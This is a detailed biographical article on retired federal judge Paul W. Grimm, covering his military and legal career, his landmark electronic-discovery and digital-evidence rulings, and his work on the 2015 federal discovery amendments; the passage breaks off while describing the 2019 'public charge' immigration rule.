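# Paul W. Grimm: a career from the Maryland federal court to Duke's Bolch Judicial Institute and the law of AI evidence

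## Legal education, Army service and Maryland practice, 1973 to 1997

Paul W. Grimm (born 1951) is a retired United States federal judge who specializes in how parties to a lawsuit find digital evidence, what it costs them, and when a court should let a jury see it. After about twenty years as an Army lawyer, prosecutor, state attorney and litigator, he became a magistrate judge of the federal trial court in Maryland in 1997 and a district judge there in 2012. He retired at the end of 2022. From January 2023 to the end of 2025 he directed the Bolch Judicial Institute, a center at Duke Law School in North Carolina that educates judges and studies the courts. In recent years he has proposed changes to the rules on AI-generated evidence. According to the Maryland State Archives' *Paul W. Grimm*, he has sat on the Maryland Supreme Court's committee on rules of practice and procedure since 2026.

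### Courts, discovery and evidence

Federal trial courts have both district judges and magistrate judges. The president nominates district judges, who serve for life if the Senate confirms them. Each court's district judges appoint its magistrate judges to renewable eight-year terms. Senator Ben Cardin of Maryland described magistrate judges' work in a debate printed in the Congressional Record as *Nomination of Paul William Grimm to Be United States District Judge* (2012). They issue search warrants, hold early hearings in criminal cases, and try misdemeanors but not felonies. In civil cases, they lead settlement talks, rule on discovery disputes that district judges refer to them, and preside over trials if the parties consent.

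Discovery is the stage before trial in which each side must give the other relevant documents and information. Parties once searched filing cabinets, but email and databases have greatly increased the amount of material. Someone must still review it before handing it over, to find what is relevant and withhold what is privileged, such as confidential messages between a client and a lawyer. Lawyers call the digital material electronically stored information (ESI) and its discovery e-discovery. *The Evidentiary Expert*, a profile for the legal news service Law360 (Broady, 2014), reports that Grimm put discovery at 70 percent of the total cost of litigation and said the figure covered only sorting the material, not gathering it. This is one judge's estimate, with no study cited to support it.

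The jury sees what a party finds in discovery only if the judge admits it. "Our juries are judges of the fact. Judges are judges of the law," Grimm testified in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Confirmation Hearings on Federal Appointments* (2012). The party offering an item, the proponent, must first authenticate it by showing that it is what the proponent says it is. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine, even if the judge is not convinced. Testimony that an email came from the defendant's usual address and mentions a meeting only the defendant and the witness knew about is normally enough. The opponent can still argue to the jury that somebody else wrote it.

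Expert evidence must pass a stricter test. Under Rule 702, the proponent must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. A judge who doubts a photograph can therefore still let the jury see it, but must find an expert's method reliable before admitting the expert's analysis of that photograph.

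### Rhetoric, law school and the Army

Broady reported that Grimm's father was an officer in the Judge Advocate General's (JAG) Corps, the Army's legal branch, and that the family lived in Okinawa and Stuttgart before settling in San Francisco. Grimm studied classical rhetoric at the University of California, Davis, where he also trained in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), and graduated summa cum laude in 1973. He attended law school on an ROTC scholarship, according to *Senate Approved Judge Grimm Confirmation with Bipartisan Vote of 92-1* (2012), from the Office of Senator Barbara A. Mikulski. He earned his law degree magna cum laude in 1976 from the University of New Mexico, where he worked on the law review and was elected to the Order of the Coif, an honor society for law graduates.

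The Federal Judicial Center's *Grimm, Paul William*, an entry in the federal judiciary's biographical directory, lists him in the JAG Corps from 1973 to 1979, which includes three years before he finished law school. His summer work explains most of that overlap. Senator Mikulski told the Senate that he prosecuted courts-martial, the military's criminal trials, during his law school summers and then served three years in the corps after graduating. Grimm told Broady that he tried 40 criminal cases between his first and second years, and joked that by the time classes resumed that fall, "you couldn't teach me anything." That would be about three cases a week over a summer, so most of them were presumably short.

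Summer duty from 1973 and full-time duty from 1976 would together account for the six years. The Army most likely counts his service from a commission he received on leaving Davis. His published biographies give neither the date of that commission nor the capacity in which he prosecuted cases as a student without a law degree, so his formal status between 1973 and 1976 remains unclear.

After law school he served as a captain at Aberdeen Proving Ground, an Army base northeast of Baltimore, which brought him to Maryland. He joined the state's bar in 1977. The Army then moved him to the Pentagon, where he was introduced to administrative law, which governs how public agencies make and defend their decisions. He soon went on to practice it for the state of Maryland.

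Grimm resigned his active-duty commission in 1979, according to the Federal Judicial Center and Senator Chuck Grassley's account in the Senate debate, though Broady gives 1980 as the end of his Army service. He stayed on as a reserve officer, occasionally returning to the Pentagon, and retired as a lieutenant colonel in 2001. Mikulski credited him with 22 years in the reserves, the full span from 1979 to 2001, but the Federal Judicial Center lists a break from 1984 to 1988, which leaves about 18 years of reserve service. His decorations include the Meritorious Service Medal and the Army Commendation Medal (Bolch Judicial Institute, 2022).

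Grimm has traced some of his views about judging to those years. He told Broady that law is a "veneer of civilization" over a selfish species and gives people a way to settle disagreements without fighting. He also said that an officer learns he can command obedience but has to earn respect, and he thought the same was true of a judge.

### Prosecutor, state lawyer and litigator

Grimm's first civilian job was at Daniels and Grimm, a general-practice partnership he set up in 1979 in Towson, just north of Baltimore. He left within about a year. From 1980 to 1981 he prosecuted misdemeanors and felonies as an assistant state's attorney in Baltimore County.

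In 1981 he moved to the office of Maryland's attorney general, where he was chief of litigation and administration for the state's Department of Licensing and Regulation until 1984. The work involved people ranging from barbershop owners to the state insurance commissioner. According to the Federal Judicial Center and the Senate debate, Grimm worked for the state, though Broady places the job in the "U.S. Attorney's Office", which is federal.

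According to Grassley's account in the Congressional Record, Grimm then spent thirteen years in private practice at two Baltimore firms. Niles, Barton and Wilmer hired him as an associate in 1984 and made him a partner the next year. He left in 1987 to manage the Baltimore branch of Jordan, Coyne, Savits and Lopata. When that firm closed the branch in 1991, he returned to Niles, Barton and Wilmer and stayed until he became a magistrate judge. From 1987 to 1989 he also served on the Maryland Home Improvement Commission, part of the licensing department he had represented as a state lawyer.

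Grassley said that in his first years at Niles, Barton and Wilmer, Grimm handled product liability, construction disputes, professional malpractice, general injury claims, and fidelity and surety cases. This is a broader mix than the commercial litigation that short biographies usually mention for this period. In fidelity and surety, a branch of insurance, a fidelity bond covers an employer against theft by its own staff, and a surety bond is a promise to pay if someone else, typically a building contractor, fails to perform a contract. Over the whole of his private practice, Grimm's clients included insurers, government agencies, corporations, partnerships, individuals, law firms and accounting firms. Since he handled malpractice cases, he was probably defending some of the lawyers and accountants against their own former clients.

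Grimm has publicly described only one matter from these years, which came to him through his old state job. While he was at Niles, Barton and Wilmer, the insurance commissioner telephoned to ask what he knew about fidelity and surety law. Grimm told Broady that he reached for a law dictionary. An insurance company had collapsed, putting construction lawsuits across the country into default, and the commissioner hired Grimm as outside counsel. New suits arrived every day in canvas sacks, and he had to bring in two associates to keep up.

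More insolvency work followed, and others began to turn to Grimm for insurance receiverships, in which a court-appointed manager takes control of a failed insurer and deals with the claims against it. Broady says Grimm's success in this field helped lead to his judicial appointment in 1997. That may be so, but the district judges who chose him were also considering a man who had prosecuted crimes, represented the state and run a law office, and nothing in the public accounts singles out the insurance cases as the reason.

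He was already writing about evidence by then. *Impeachment and Rehabilitation under the Maryland Rules of Evidence: An Attorney's Guide* (Grimm, 1994), a 53-page article in the *University of Baltimore Law Review*, covers two linked parts of trial practice. Impeachment is an attack on a witness's credibility, for instance by confronting the witness with an earlier statement that contradicts the testimony. Rehabilitation is the attempt to repair the damage. Although the article was about questioning witnesses rather than about email and databases, it had the practical bent of his later work.

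### Teaching and practice guides

Grimm began teaching in 1990 as an adjunct professor at the University of Maryland's law school, while still managing the Jordan, Coyne office. He also began teaching at the University of Baltimore School of Law in 1997, the year he joined the bench. According to the Congressional Record, he was still on the adjunct faculty of both schools in December 2012, when the Senate voted on his district judgeship.

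Grimm taught evidence, civil procedure and discovery. According to a biography from the American Law Institute, a national body of judges, lawyers and scholars to which he belongs, he also taught a more specialized course at Baltimore on the discovery of electronically stored evidence and related pretrial practice. He was ruling on such disputes as a judge at the time.

According to the Bolch Judicial Institute, the University of Maryland named Grimm its outstanding adjunct professor of the year in 2002, 2006 and 2013. He received the third award after becoming a district judge, so he had kept teaching after the promotion. The Maryland State Archives entry lists only the first two awards.

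He also wrote for practicing lawyers. The Maryland State Archives credits him as co-author of *Discovery Problems and Their Solutions* (2004) and *Discovery: Problems and Solutions* (March 2005), whose titles are so similar that they may well be two versions of one book. Both date from his time as a magistrate judge, when he regularly handled discovery disputes.

Besides his university courses, Grimm taught in continuing education programs for lawyers and judges around the country. Senator Barbara A. Mikulski told the judiciary committee that his students in the Maryland legal community had included paralegals. The Maryland Institute for the Continuing Professional Education of Lawyers gave him its distinguished service award in 1998, and the Maryland Bar Foundation honored him in 2001 for advancing professional competence. He also helped the mock trial team at Towson High School, according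 to Mikulski's office.

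## Magistrate judge: rulings on electronic discovery and digital evidence, 1997 to 2012

In the decade after Grimm joined the bench, the discovery disputes that district judges referred to magistrate judges increasingly concerned email and databases. *Hopson v. Mayor and City Council of Baltimore* (2005), an opinion he wrote for the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, begins with such a referral. In it, he cited a consultant's estimates that e-discovery firms earned $40 million in 1999 and $832 million in 2004. He had few appellate precedents on the new questions, because a party usually cannot appeal a discovery ruling until the case is over, and most cases settle first.

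In *Miskin v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), Grimm ruled that a judge deciding a case without a trial must ignore documents that nobody has sworn to or authenticated. In 2004 he co-wrote an article on computer-generated evidence for the *Maryland Bar Journal*. He was chief magistrate judge from 2006 to 2012. The post was largely administrative and gave his rulings no extra legal force, but lawyers well outside Maryland read them. The lawyers Boehning and Toal wrote in a June 2008 review of his work that he was "slowly but surely" writing a treatise on electronic discovery.

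### Hopson v. Baltimore: exchanging files without losing privilege

In *Hopson*, Black police officers sued Baltimore and its police department, alleging racial discrimination in the disciplinary system going back to 1992. They requested many paper and electronic records. The department objected to the burden, and its IT manager swore an affidavit about his small staff but did not estimate the hours or the cost.

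The department also worried about the burden of reviewing so many files for privilege, because missing even one privileged document could mean losing the privilege. Some courts treated an accidental disclosure as a waiver, sometimes for every other communication on the same subject. Others found waiver only where the party had been grossly negligent, and a middle group weighed how careful it had been. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, had not decided which approach applied in large civil cases, but two of its decisions from the 1980s made Grimm fear it would be strict.

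Lawyers had begun to use contracts to protect their clients' privileged files. Under a "clawback" agreement, a party that hands over a privileged file by mistake can demand it back. Under a "quick peek" agreement, one side looks through the other's unreviewed files and picks the ones it wants, and the owner then checks only those for privilege. Grimm doubted that either arrangement was safe, because a contract may not bind people who never signed it. Someone else who later sued the police department could argue that the privilege had been waived.

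His solution was for the judge to order the exchange. He relied on a 1978 appeals court decision, *Transamerica v. IBM*. IBM had produced 17 million pages on a rushed schedule that a judge had set in an earlier case, and some privileged documents had slipped through. The appeals court held that IBM had waived nothing, because a party does not waive privilege by handing over what a court compels. Grimm concluded that a party would be protected if the judge independently checked that its screening plan was reasonable and then issued an order. The party also had to screen its files as well as the volume, the time and its resources allowed, and claim the privilege promptly once it found a mistake. He warned lawyers that this did not let them skip the review "with a wink and a nod."

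Grimm gave the two sides 30 days to meet, with their computer staff, and draft a plan. The case later settled, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hopson v. Baltimore*, apparently without an appeals court ruling on his theory.

Congress largely resolved the problem in September 2008 by enacting Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A party that discloses a privileged document by accident now keeps the privilege if it took reasonable care beforehand and acted promptly afterward. A federal judge can also order that disclosure in a case does not waive privilege, and that order binds people outside the case in other federal and state courts. Broady reported that *Hopson* "directly informed" the rule. The drafters' explanatory note supports this by quoting Grimm's point that reading every record for privilege can cost far more than a case justifies. But the drafters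 went further than Grimm, who thought an order would protect only a party that had screened its files reasonably. Their note allows a judge to protect a party however little care it took.

### Lorraine v. Markel: five questions for a digital exhibit

*Lorraine v. Markel American Insurance Company* (2007) arose from a lightning strike on a yacht, the *Chessie*, in the Chesapeake Bay in May 2004. The insurer, Markel, paid for some repairs. Months later the owners, Jack Lorraine and Beverly Mack, pulled the boat out of the water and found hull damage, which Markel refused to cover. An arbitrator found that lightning had caused part of the damage and awarded $14,100. The owners argued that he could decide only whether lightning was to blame, and that if it was, Markel owed the full $36,000 they had claimed. Markel argued that he could also set the amount.

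Both sides asked Grimm for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial where the important facts are not in dispute. He found the arbitration agreement ambiguous, so he would normally have turned to the emails in which the lawyers negotiated it. But both sides had attached printouts of them to their motions without an affidavit identifying them. He denied both motions and left the parties free to try again with proper evidence.

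He then wrote about 100 pages on how to get digital evidence admitted. He acknowledged that this was more than the case required, and said that he had found no comprehensive treatment of the subject and that lawyers needed one. His method was to put five questions to any digital exhibit:

1. Is it relevant, meaning that it makes some fact that matters to the case more or less probable (Rule 401)?
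2. Is it authentic (Rule 901)?
3. Is it hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true, and if so, does an exception apply (Rules 801 to 807)?
4. Is it an original or an acceptable duplicate, or is there a good reason to accept other proof of its contents (Rules 1001 to 1008)?
5. Does the danger of unfair prejudice, or a similar problem, substantially outweigh its value as evidence (Rule 403)?

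Suppose that during the negotiations Markel's lawyer had emailed the owners' lawyer: "The arbitrator decides only whether lightning caused the damage. If it did, Markel pays the $36,000." The owners now offer a printout as evidence. The email is relevant because it makes their reading of the agreement more likely to be correct, and even a slight effect would be enough. Grimm advised lawyers to tell the judge every purpose for which they offer an exhibit, since a judge who rejects one purpose may accept another.

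The lawyer who received the email can authenticate it by swearing that it is genuine. Otherwise, the owners can point to the sender's address, to details that only the negotiators knew, or to signs that it answered an earlier message. Metadata, the information stored with a file about who created or changed it and when, may help. A hash value, a number computed from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if anyone alters them, may also help. If Markel handed over the email in discovery, some courts presume that it is genuine. The owners could also ask Markel to admit that it is.

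Whether the message is hearsay depends on what it is offered to prove. Words that make a contract are called a verbal act, and they matter because the lawyer wrote them, whether or not they were true. Grimm said the real emails would have escaped the hearsay rule on this ground, but neither side had made the argument. If the message also said that a surveyor had seen burn marks on the hull, and the owners offered it to prove the burns, that would raise a hearsay problem. The owners could probably still use it against Markel as a statement by Markel's own agent, but Markel could not offer its own lawyer's words on that ground.

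A printout counts as an original if it accurately reflects the stored data. Because the dispute is over what the email said, the owners' lawyer could not describe it from memory instead, unless, for example, the email had been lost and the owners had not destroyed it in bad faith. A dry message about an arbitrator's powers would easily pass the test for unfair prejudice, but if it also contained crude insults, a judge might want those removed first.

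An affidavit from one of the lawyers and a sentence explaining the purpose of the emails would probably have been enough in *Lorraine*. Grimm wrote that a failure to authenticate is almost always "a self-inflicted injury."

Other digital exhibits are harder. Grimm compared two rulings on computer records. An appeals court had admitted police records without proof of their accuracy, while a bankruptcy panel had adopted an eleven-step test for a credit card company's records. He told lawyers to prepare for the stricter judge if the exhibit was vital. He also wrote that a record made entirely by a machine, such as the time a fax machine prints on a page, cannot be hearsay because no person made a statement. The party offering it may have to show that the system gives accurate results. Digitally enhanced photographs might require expert testimony. In a Connecticut murder case, prosecutors had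 used Photoshop to lay images of the defendant's teeth over photographs of bite marks, and the appeals court faulted them for calling a witness who could not explain how the software had done it.

### Objections to Lorraine, and its use in later cases

In *Lorraine v Markel* (2007), an article in the *Digital Evidence and Electronic Signature Law Review*, Esler argued that Grimm should not have issued the opinion. The Constitution allows federal courts to decide only live disputes, and according to Esler the parties had told the court on February 2, 2007 that they had settled. Grimm refused their motions by letter a few days later and issued the long opinion in May. Neither side had challenged the other's exhibits, and only about $22,000 was at stake. Esler thought that a law review article in the form of a judicial opinion would carry too much authority, raise the standard for digital evidence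 and make lawsuits more expensive.

Grimm's reason for writing *Lorraine*, that lawyers needed guidance, does not explain why the guidance had to be a judicial opinion. Still, a trial court's opinion binds no other judge, so courts that followed *Lorraine* chose to. Esler was right that lawyers usually agree that a document is genuine, and Grimm gave such agreements only a paragraph. But Esler got the fifth question backward, writing that an exhibit's value must substantially outweigh the danger of prejudice. Rule 403 favors admission, so a judge can exclude the exhibit only if the danger substantially outweighs the value.

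Others liked the breadth that Esler criticized. David Cross, a lawyer for the officers in *Hopson*, told Broady that Grimm wrote his decisions "like law review articles", which made them useful beyond the case at hand. By March 2008, the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, was quoting the passage setting out the five questions. In June 2024, every member of a Maryland State Bar Association panel recommended the opinion as an outline for admitting or challenging digital evidence, according to the association's *Electronic Exhibits and Trial Evidence*.

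Esler's fear of a higher standard came partly true in Maryland's own courts. In *Griffin v. State* (2011), a murder case, prosecutors offered a printout from a MySpace page to show that the defendant's girlfriend had threatened a witness. The page had her photograph and birth date, and a police officer testified that it was hers. Maryland's highest court, citing *Lorraine*, held that this was not enough because somebody else could have created the page or posted the threat. It ordered a new trial and suggested authenticating such pages by asking the supposed author, searching her computer or getting records from the website. The ruling is consistent with Grimm's remark that digital evidence "may require greater scrutiny" than paper. But he had also endorsed Rule 901's lenient reasonable-jury test, under which the photograph and birth date might have been enough.

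The same court adopted the reasonable-jury test in *Sublet v. State* (2015), which decided three social media cases together. In one, the court upheld the exclusion of Facebook pages where the account holder had shared her password and denied writing some of the posts. It upheld the admission of Twitter and Facebook messages in the other two, where more evidence connected the messages to the people said to have written them. The decision brought Maryland close to the standard Grimm had described in 2007. He had already criticized *Griffin* in an article.

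### Victor Stanley I: privilege and an unproven keyword search

The privilege problem from *Hopson* arose again in *Victor Stanley, Inc. v. Creative Pipe, Inc.* (2008), in which a maker of outdoor furniture accused a competitor of copying its designs. Creative Pipe first proposed a clawback agreement of the kind discussed in *Hopson*. The district judge, Marvin Garbis, then extended the discovery deadline by four months. According to the opinion, Creative Pipe's lawyers dropped the proposal and told the court that they now had time to review each document for privilege.

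They did not do that review. For files with searchable text, they used about 70 keywords to find the privileged ones and handed over the rest. They ended up disclosing 165 documents that they later claimed were privileged. Grimm used the middle approach to waiver. *Tossing Privilege Overboard* (Nelson, 2008) reports that he looked at the precautions taken, the number and extent of the disclosures, and any delay in correcting the mistake. He ruled that Creative Pipe had waived any privilege in all 165 documents.

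Grimm faulted Creative Pipe for failing to show that its privilege search was reliable, not for using keywords. The parties had agreed on nearly five pages of search terms for finding relevant files, according to Electronic Discovery Law's *Finding that Production of Privileged ESI Effected Waiver, Court Describes Risks* (2008). But Security Kernels' *Search Protocol Sufficiency Challenges Recognized; Testability Required* (2008) quotes Grimm's finding that Creative Pipe's lawyers were "regrettably vague" about the keywords for the privilege search. A poor list of keywords misses documents without anyone noticing, so he expected a party to test its search, for instance by reading a sample of the files the keywords had not caught.

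Testing costs money, and some lawyers worried that every discovery dispute would now need an expert. Grimm answered that he was asking only for reliable information from a qualified person instead of a lawyer's assurance, and only when the opponent challenged the search. That seems reasonable for a party with thousands of files, but less so in a small case where the test might cost more than reading everything. Creative Pipe could have avoided the question by keeping its clawback agreement and asking Grimm to approve it. Rule 502, enacted four months later, would probably not have protected the company without such an order, because the rule also requires reasonable precautions.

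### Mancia v. Mayflower: reasonable inquiry and cooperation

Later in 2008, Grimm addressed lawyers' conduct in *Mancia v. Mayflower Textile Services*, in which laundry workers in Harford County, Maryland, sued for overtime pay. The employers had made the kind of stock objections to discovery that he had criticized in *Hopson*. Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every discovery request, response and objection. The signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry, has no improper purpose and is not imposing an unreasonable burden given what is at stake. Grimm thought the employers' lawyers had probably broken the rule by objecting without first finding out whether the requests were burdensome.

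Grimm was also concerned that the workers had asked for too much, according to Electronic Discovery Law's *Court Highlights Cooperation Requirements of Discovery Under Rule 26* (2008). He raised proportionality, the rule that discovery must be worth its cost and burden, on his own initiative. Insurance Journal's *Maryland Federal Magistrate Orders Lawyers to Cooperate* (2008) reported that he told each side to estimate the best and worst outcomes and share the figures. The two sides then had to work out how much discovery a case of that value justified and the cheapest way to do it. For example, a dispute over a few thousand dollars in wages could hardly justify $50,000 of searching.

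In *Mancia*, Grimm argued that the adversary system does not require lawyers to obstruct discovery, though many feel that helping an opponent is disloyal to their client. Lawyers can argue vigorously about what the facts mean, but the rules require them to disclose those facts, and fighting over discovery usually costs the client money. He endorsed a proclamation on cooperation that the Sedona Conference had issued that summer. Other judges have since cited *Mancia* often when rejecting stock objections. Its method depends on honest estimates from both sides, though each has a reason to skew its own.

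### Victor Stanley II: destroyed files and conflicting standards

Creative Pipe was soon before Grimm again, over something more serious. Its president, Mark Pappas, had deleted thousands of files after the lawsuit began, despite court orders to preserve them, and had used software that made some of them unrecoverable. Destroying or losing evidence that a party has a duty to keep is called spoliation, and in September 2010 Grimm wrote that this was the worst example he had seen in nearly fourteen years on the bench.

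He recommended that Victor Stanley win its copyright claim by default, which would leave only the remedy to decide. He also proposed treating Pappas's conduct as contempt of court and jailing him for up to two years unless he paid the legal fees and costs that the destruction had caused Victor Stanley.

Garbis, the district judge, accepted most of this but refused to order in advance that Pappas be jailed if he failed to pay. He thought this inappropriate when nobody had yet calculated what Pappas owed. In January 2011 Grimm set the amount at just over $1 million. Garbis's change was sensible, since a court could still hold Pappas in contempt later if he was able to pay and refused.

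Fourth Circuit law was enough to deal with Pappas, but Grimm again went further than he needed to and added a twelve-page table comparing the spoliation rules of the federal circuits. The circuits disagreed about how far the duty to keep evidence reached and how blameworthy a party had to be before a judge could punish it. They disagreed most sharply over the adverse inference instruction, in which a judge tells jurors that they may assume the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. Some circuits required bad faith, the Fourth required willful conduct, and the Second, which includes New York, allowed the instruction for mere negligence. A company with offices across the country could not know which rule would apply, so the safe course was to follow the strictest one and keep almost everything, at great expense. Grimm had no power to resolve the conflict, which lasted until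 the 2015 discovery amendments set a national standard for lost electronic files.

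## District judge, rule-maker and institute director, 2009 to 2025

Chief Justice John Roberts appointed Grimm, then still a magistrate judge, to the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules in 2009. The committee's judges, lawyers and scholars draft changes to federal civil procedure. Grimm chaired its discovery subcommittee from 2010 until September 2015. *Proportionality in the Post-Hoc Analysis of Pre-Litigation Preservation Decisions* (Grimm, Berman and colleagues, 2008) had already discussed one of the questions he would face there, namely how a judge should assess, after the fact, what a party chose to keep before a lawsuit began.

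### The 2015 discovery amendments

In May 2010 the committee brought about 200 judges, lawyers and scholars to Duke Law School to discuss the state of civil litigation. The participants concluded that the system worked reasonably well but needed more cooperation, more proportionality and earlier management by judges. Judge David Campbell, who later chaired the committee, wrote in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2014) that a new subcommittee under Judge John Koeltl of New York drafted the change on proportionality, while Grimm's subcommittee drafted the rule on lost electronic files. A panel on e-discovery had unanimously requested that rule. The proportionality change was not mainly Grimm's, though he had a say in both as a member of the full committee, which approved the final versions unanimously in April 2014.

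That change is in Rule 26(b)(1), which defines what a party can obtain in discovery. Since December 1, 2015, unprivileged material has had to be both relevant to a claim or defense and "proportional to the needs of the case." The rule lists six things to consider:

1. the importance of the issues at stake
2. the amount of money in dispute
3. each side's access to the relevant information
4. each side's resources
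5. how much the discovery would help to resolve the issues
6. whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit

Suppose a saleswoman sues her former employer for $30,000 in unpaid commissions and asks for every email that twelve managers sent over five years. Collecting and reviewing them would cost $90,000. The company holds nearly all the information and can afford the search, which favors her. But the search would cost three times what she could win, the dispute matters little to anyone else, and most of the emails will have nothing to do with her pay. A judge would probably refuse the full request and order the company to hand over its sales records and the emails of the two managers who set her commissions, for the months in dispute, at a cost of perhaps $5,000.

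If she claimed instead that the company withheld commissions from women, a wider search could be justified for the same $30,000. The issue would matter to more people, and the managers' emails might be the only evidence of their motives. In its explanatory note, the committee tells judges to consider public and private values that a money award cannot address.

Most of these factors had been in the rules since 1983, when the committee also introduced the lawyer's certification that Grimm later enforced in *Mancia*. The committee added two more in 1993. In 2000 it added a reminder because judges were not using the factors. By 2015 they were in a separate provision on when a judge must limit discovery. Moving them into the definition of discovery required lawyers to consider them before making a request, much as Grimm had told both sides to do in *Mancia*.

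The surveys prepared for the Duke conference gave mixed evidence of the need for this. The Federal Judicial Center questioned lawyers in 3,550 cases that ended in late 2008. More than half said discovery had cost about the right amount given their client's stakes, and a quarter said it had cost too much. Yet in surveys of the American Bar Association's litigation section and of an association of mostly plaintiffs' employment lawyers, over 80 percent agreed that discovery costs were too high in small cases. The Center's figures are better evidence of how common the problem was, because it asked lawyers about a particular case rather than their general impression, but they don't rule out a serious problem in small cases.

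The committee published its proposals in August 2013 and received more than 2,300 written comments. Campbell reported that opponents saw proportionality as a new limit that would favor defendants. They expected defendants to object to every request as disproportionate, forcing plaintiffs to justify each one. This would be hardest on plaintiffs who start with little information. A worker who suspects discrimination, for example, cannot easily explain why emails that only the employer has read are worth the cost of searching. Some critics also distrusted the drafters because they believed many were conservatives who had defended corporations. Pettit-Toledo called this concern well-founded in *The Politics of Proportionality in State Civil Rulemaking*.

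The committee made several concessions. It dropped a plan to cut the usual limit on depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial, from ten per side to five. It moved the importance of the issues ahead of the amount of money in the list of factors. The revised note states that the party seeking discovery does not have to prove proportionality, and that the rule does not authorize stock objections. The final text also includes a new factor, each side's access to information, which should help a plaintiff whose opponent has all the documents. These are real protections, but a plaintiff who faces an objection will still have to give the judge some reason to overrule it.

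Judges and scholars disagreed about how much had changed. *Proportionality Today* (2016) quotes a federal court in Washington State saying that the amendments had "dramatically changed" what parties could discover. Klonoff gave *Application of the New “Proportionality” Discovery Rule in Class Actions* the subtitle "Much Ado About Nothing." A review on the legal website Jotwell endorsed scholar Adam Steinman's prediction that the outcome would depend on how trial judges applied the rule case by case. These views interpret the rule and do not measure what happened to plaintiffs. Measuring that would be difficult because courts keep no record of the requests that lawyers decided not to make or of what the withheld documents would have proved.

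Rule 37(e), which Grimm's subcommittee drafted, dealt with the conflict he had set out in his table in *Victor Stanley II*. It applies when a party loses electronic files that it should have kept for a lawsuit. If the party took reasonable steps to keep them, or the other side can get the same information elsewhere, the judge cannot impose penalties under the rule. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may do only what is needed to cure the harm, such as letting the parties tell the jury about the missing files. The judge may impose the harshest measures, which are an adverse inference instruction, dismissal and a default judgment, only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information.

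A company that forgets to switch off automatic deletion therefore no longer risks an adverse inference in New York for negligence alone, but someone who wipes files to defeat a lawsuit, as Mark Pappas did, still risks losing the whole case. In *The 2015 amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, Jablonski described the rule as a "safe harbor" that would reduce the cost of keeping too much data. However, a party can lose crucial evidence through its opponent's carelessness and get only a partial remedy, because intent is hard to prove. The rule also covers only electronic information, so the circuits still differ over paper and physical evidence.

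### The Duke thesis and guidelines

Grimm was studying for a master's degree in judicial studies at Duke when the amendments took effect, and he wrote his 2016 thesis on the search for proportionality in discovery. He published it as *Are We Insane?* (Grimm, 2017), a 76-page article in the *Review of Litigation*. The title probably plays on the saying that insanity means doing the same thing repeatedly and expecting a different result, since the committee had already amended the rules to promote proportionality in 1983, 1993 and 2000. *Practical Ways to Achieve Proportionality During Discovery and Reduce Costs* (Grimm, 2017) followed, a shorter article on what could be done before trial.

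Duke had also been preparing advice for the lawyers and judges who would use the new rule. According to the Bolch Judicial Institute's *Guidelines and Best Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments* (2018), the project began at a conference in November 2014 with more than 70 practitioners and 15 federal judges. Judge Lee Rosenthal of Texas and Professor Steven Gensler wrote the first draft, and 32 practitioners worked on it for nine months. Grimm led the steering committee for the third edition, which came out in April 2021.

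The first guideline in the Bolch Judicial Institute's *Guidelines and Best Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments Concerning Proportionality* repeats that discovery must be relevant and proportional. It adds that the amendments do not change the parties' rights and obligations or create new burdens. That follows the drafters' reply to their critics but is hard to reconcile with the Washington court's view that the change was dramatic. The guidelines are advisory, so a judge who agrees with that court need not follow them.

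### Confirmation and three rulings

President Barack Obama nominated Grimm as a district judge on February 16, 2012, to succeed Benson Legg. The American Bar Association's reviewers unanimously gave him their highest rating, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved him by voice vote on June 7. He then waited six months for a vote by the full Senate. In the Senate debate, Senator Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, blamed the delay on Republican obstruction. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, replied that the Senate had already confirmed more judges that year than in 2008. Neither objected to Grimm. The Senate confirmed him by 92 votes to 1 on December 3, and he received his commission three days later.

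Senator Ben Cardin told the Senate that Grimm estimated he had presided over about 50 civil trials and 150 misdemeanor trials as a magistrate judge, before he became a district judge. As a district judge, he heard several cases about the extent of federal agencies' powers. Three of his best-known rulings went to the Fourth Circuit, which gave none of them lasting approval on the main question.

**E-cigarettes.** A 2009 law requires companies to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling new tobacco products. In 2016 the FDA extended this requirement to e-cigarettes, which were already on sale, and gave manufacturers time to apply. In August 2017 it postponed the deadline for most e-cigarettes to August 2022 without inviting public comment. Health organizations and pediatricians sued. In May 2019 Grimm ruled that the FDA had no power to suspend a requirement imposed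 by Congress, and that it should have asked for comments first. FDA Law Blog's *Holidays and Red Herrings* quotes him calling the postponement a "wholesale suspension."

The original deadline had passed by then, so Grimm had to decide how to replace the one he had struck down. His July 2019 order in *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, gave companies ten months to apply. Products could stay on sale for up to a year after that while the FDA reviewed them. The health groups had wanted a four-month deadline. The FDA warned that this could suddenly empty the market and drive former smokers back to cigarettes, and Grimm took the risk seriously. But he found that manufacturers had purposely avoided applying and would probably keep stalling without a deadline.

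Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Cigar Association of America* (2020) objected that Grimm had in effect written a regulation, when a judge would normally send the matter back to the agency. Grimm could answer that the ten-month deadline came from the FDA's own fallback proposal, although the agency had first asked him to leave the decision to it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *In re Cigar Association of America* (2020) dismissed the e-cigarette companies' appeal as moot because the FDA had issued new guidance in January 2020 with the same deadline, May 12, 2020. The court therefore did not settle the argument.

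**The "public charge" rule.** Immigration law allows officials to refuse a green card to anyone likely to become a "public charge." Under guidance from 1999, this meant someone who would depend mainly on the government, through cash assistance or long-term care in an institution. In August 2019 the Department of Homeland Security replaced that test with one that covered anyone likely to receive public benefits, including food stamps, Medicaid and housing aid, for more than 12 months in any 36-month period. Two benefits received in the same month counted as two months.

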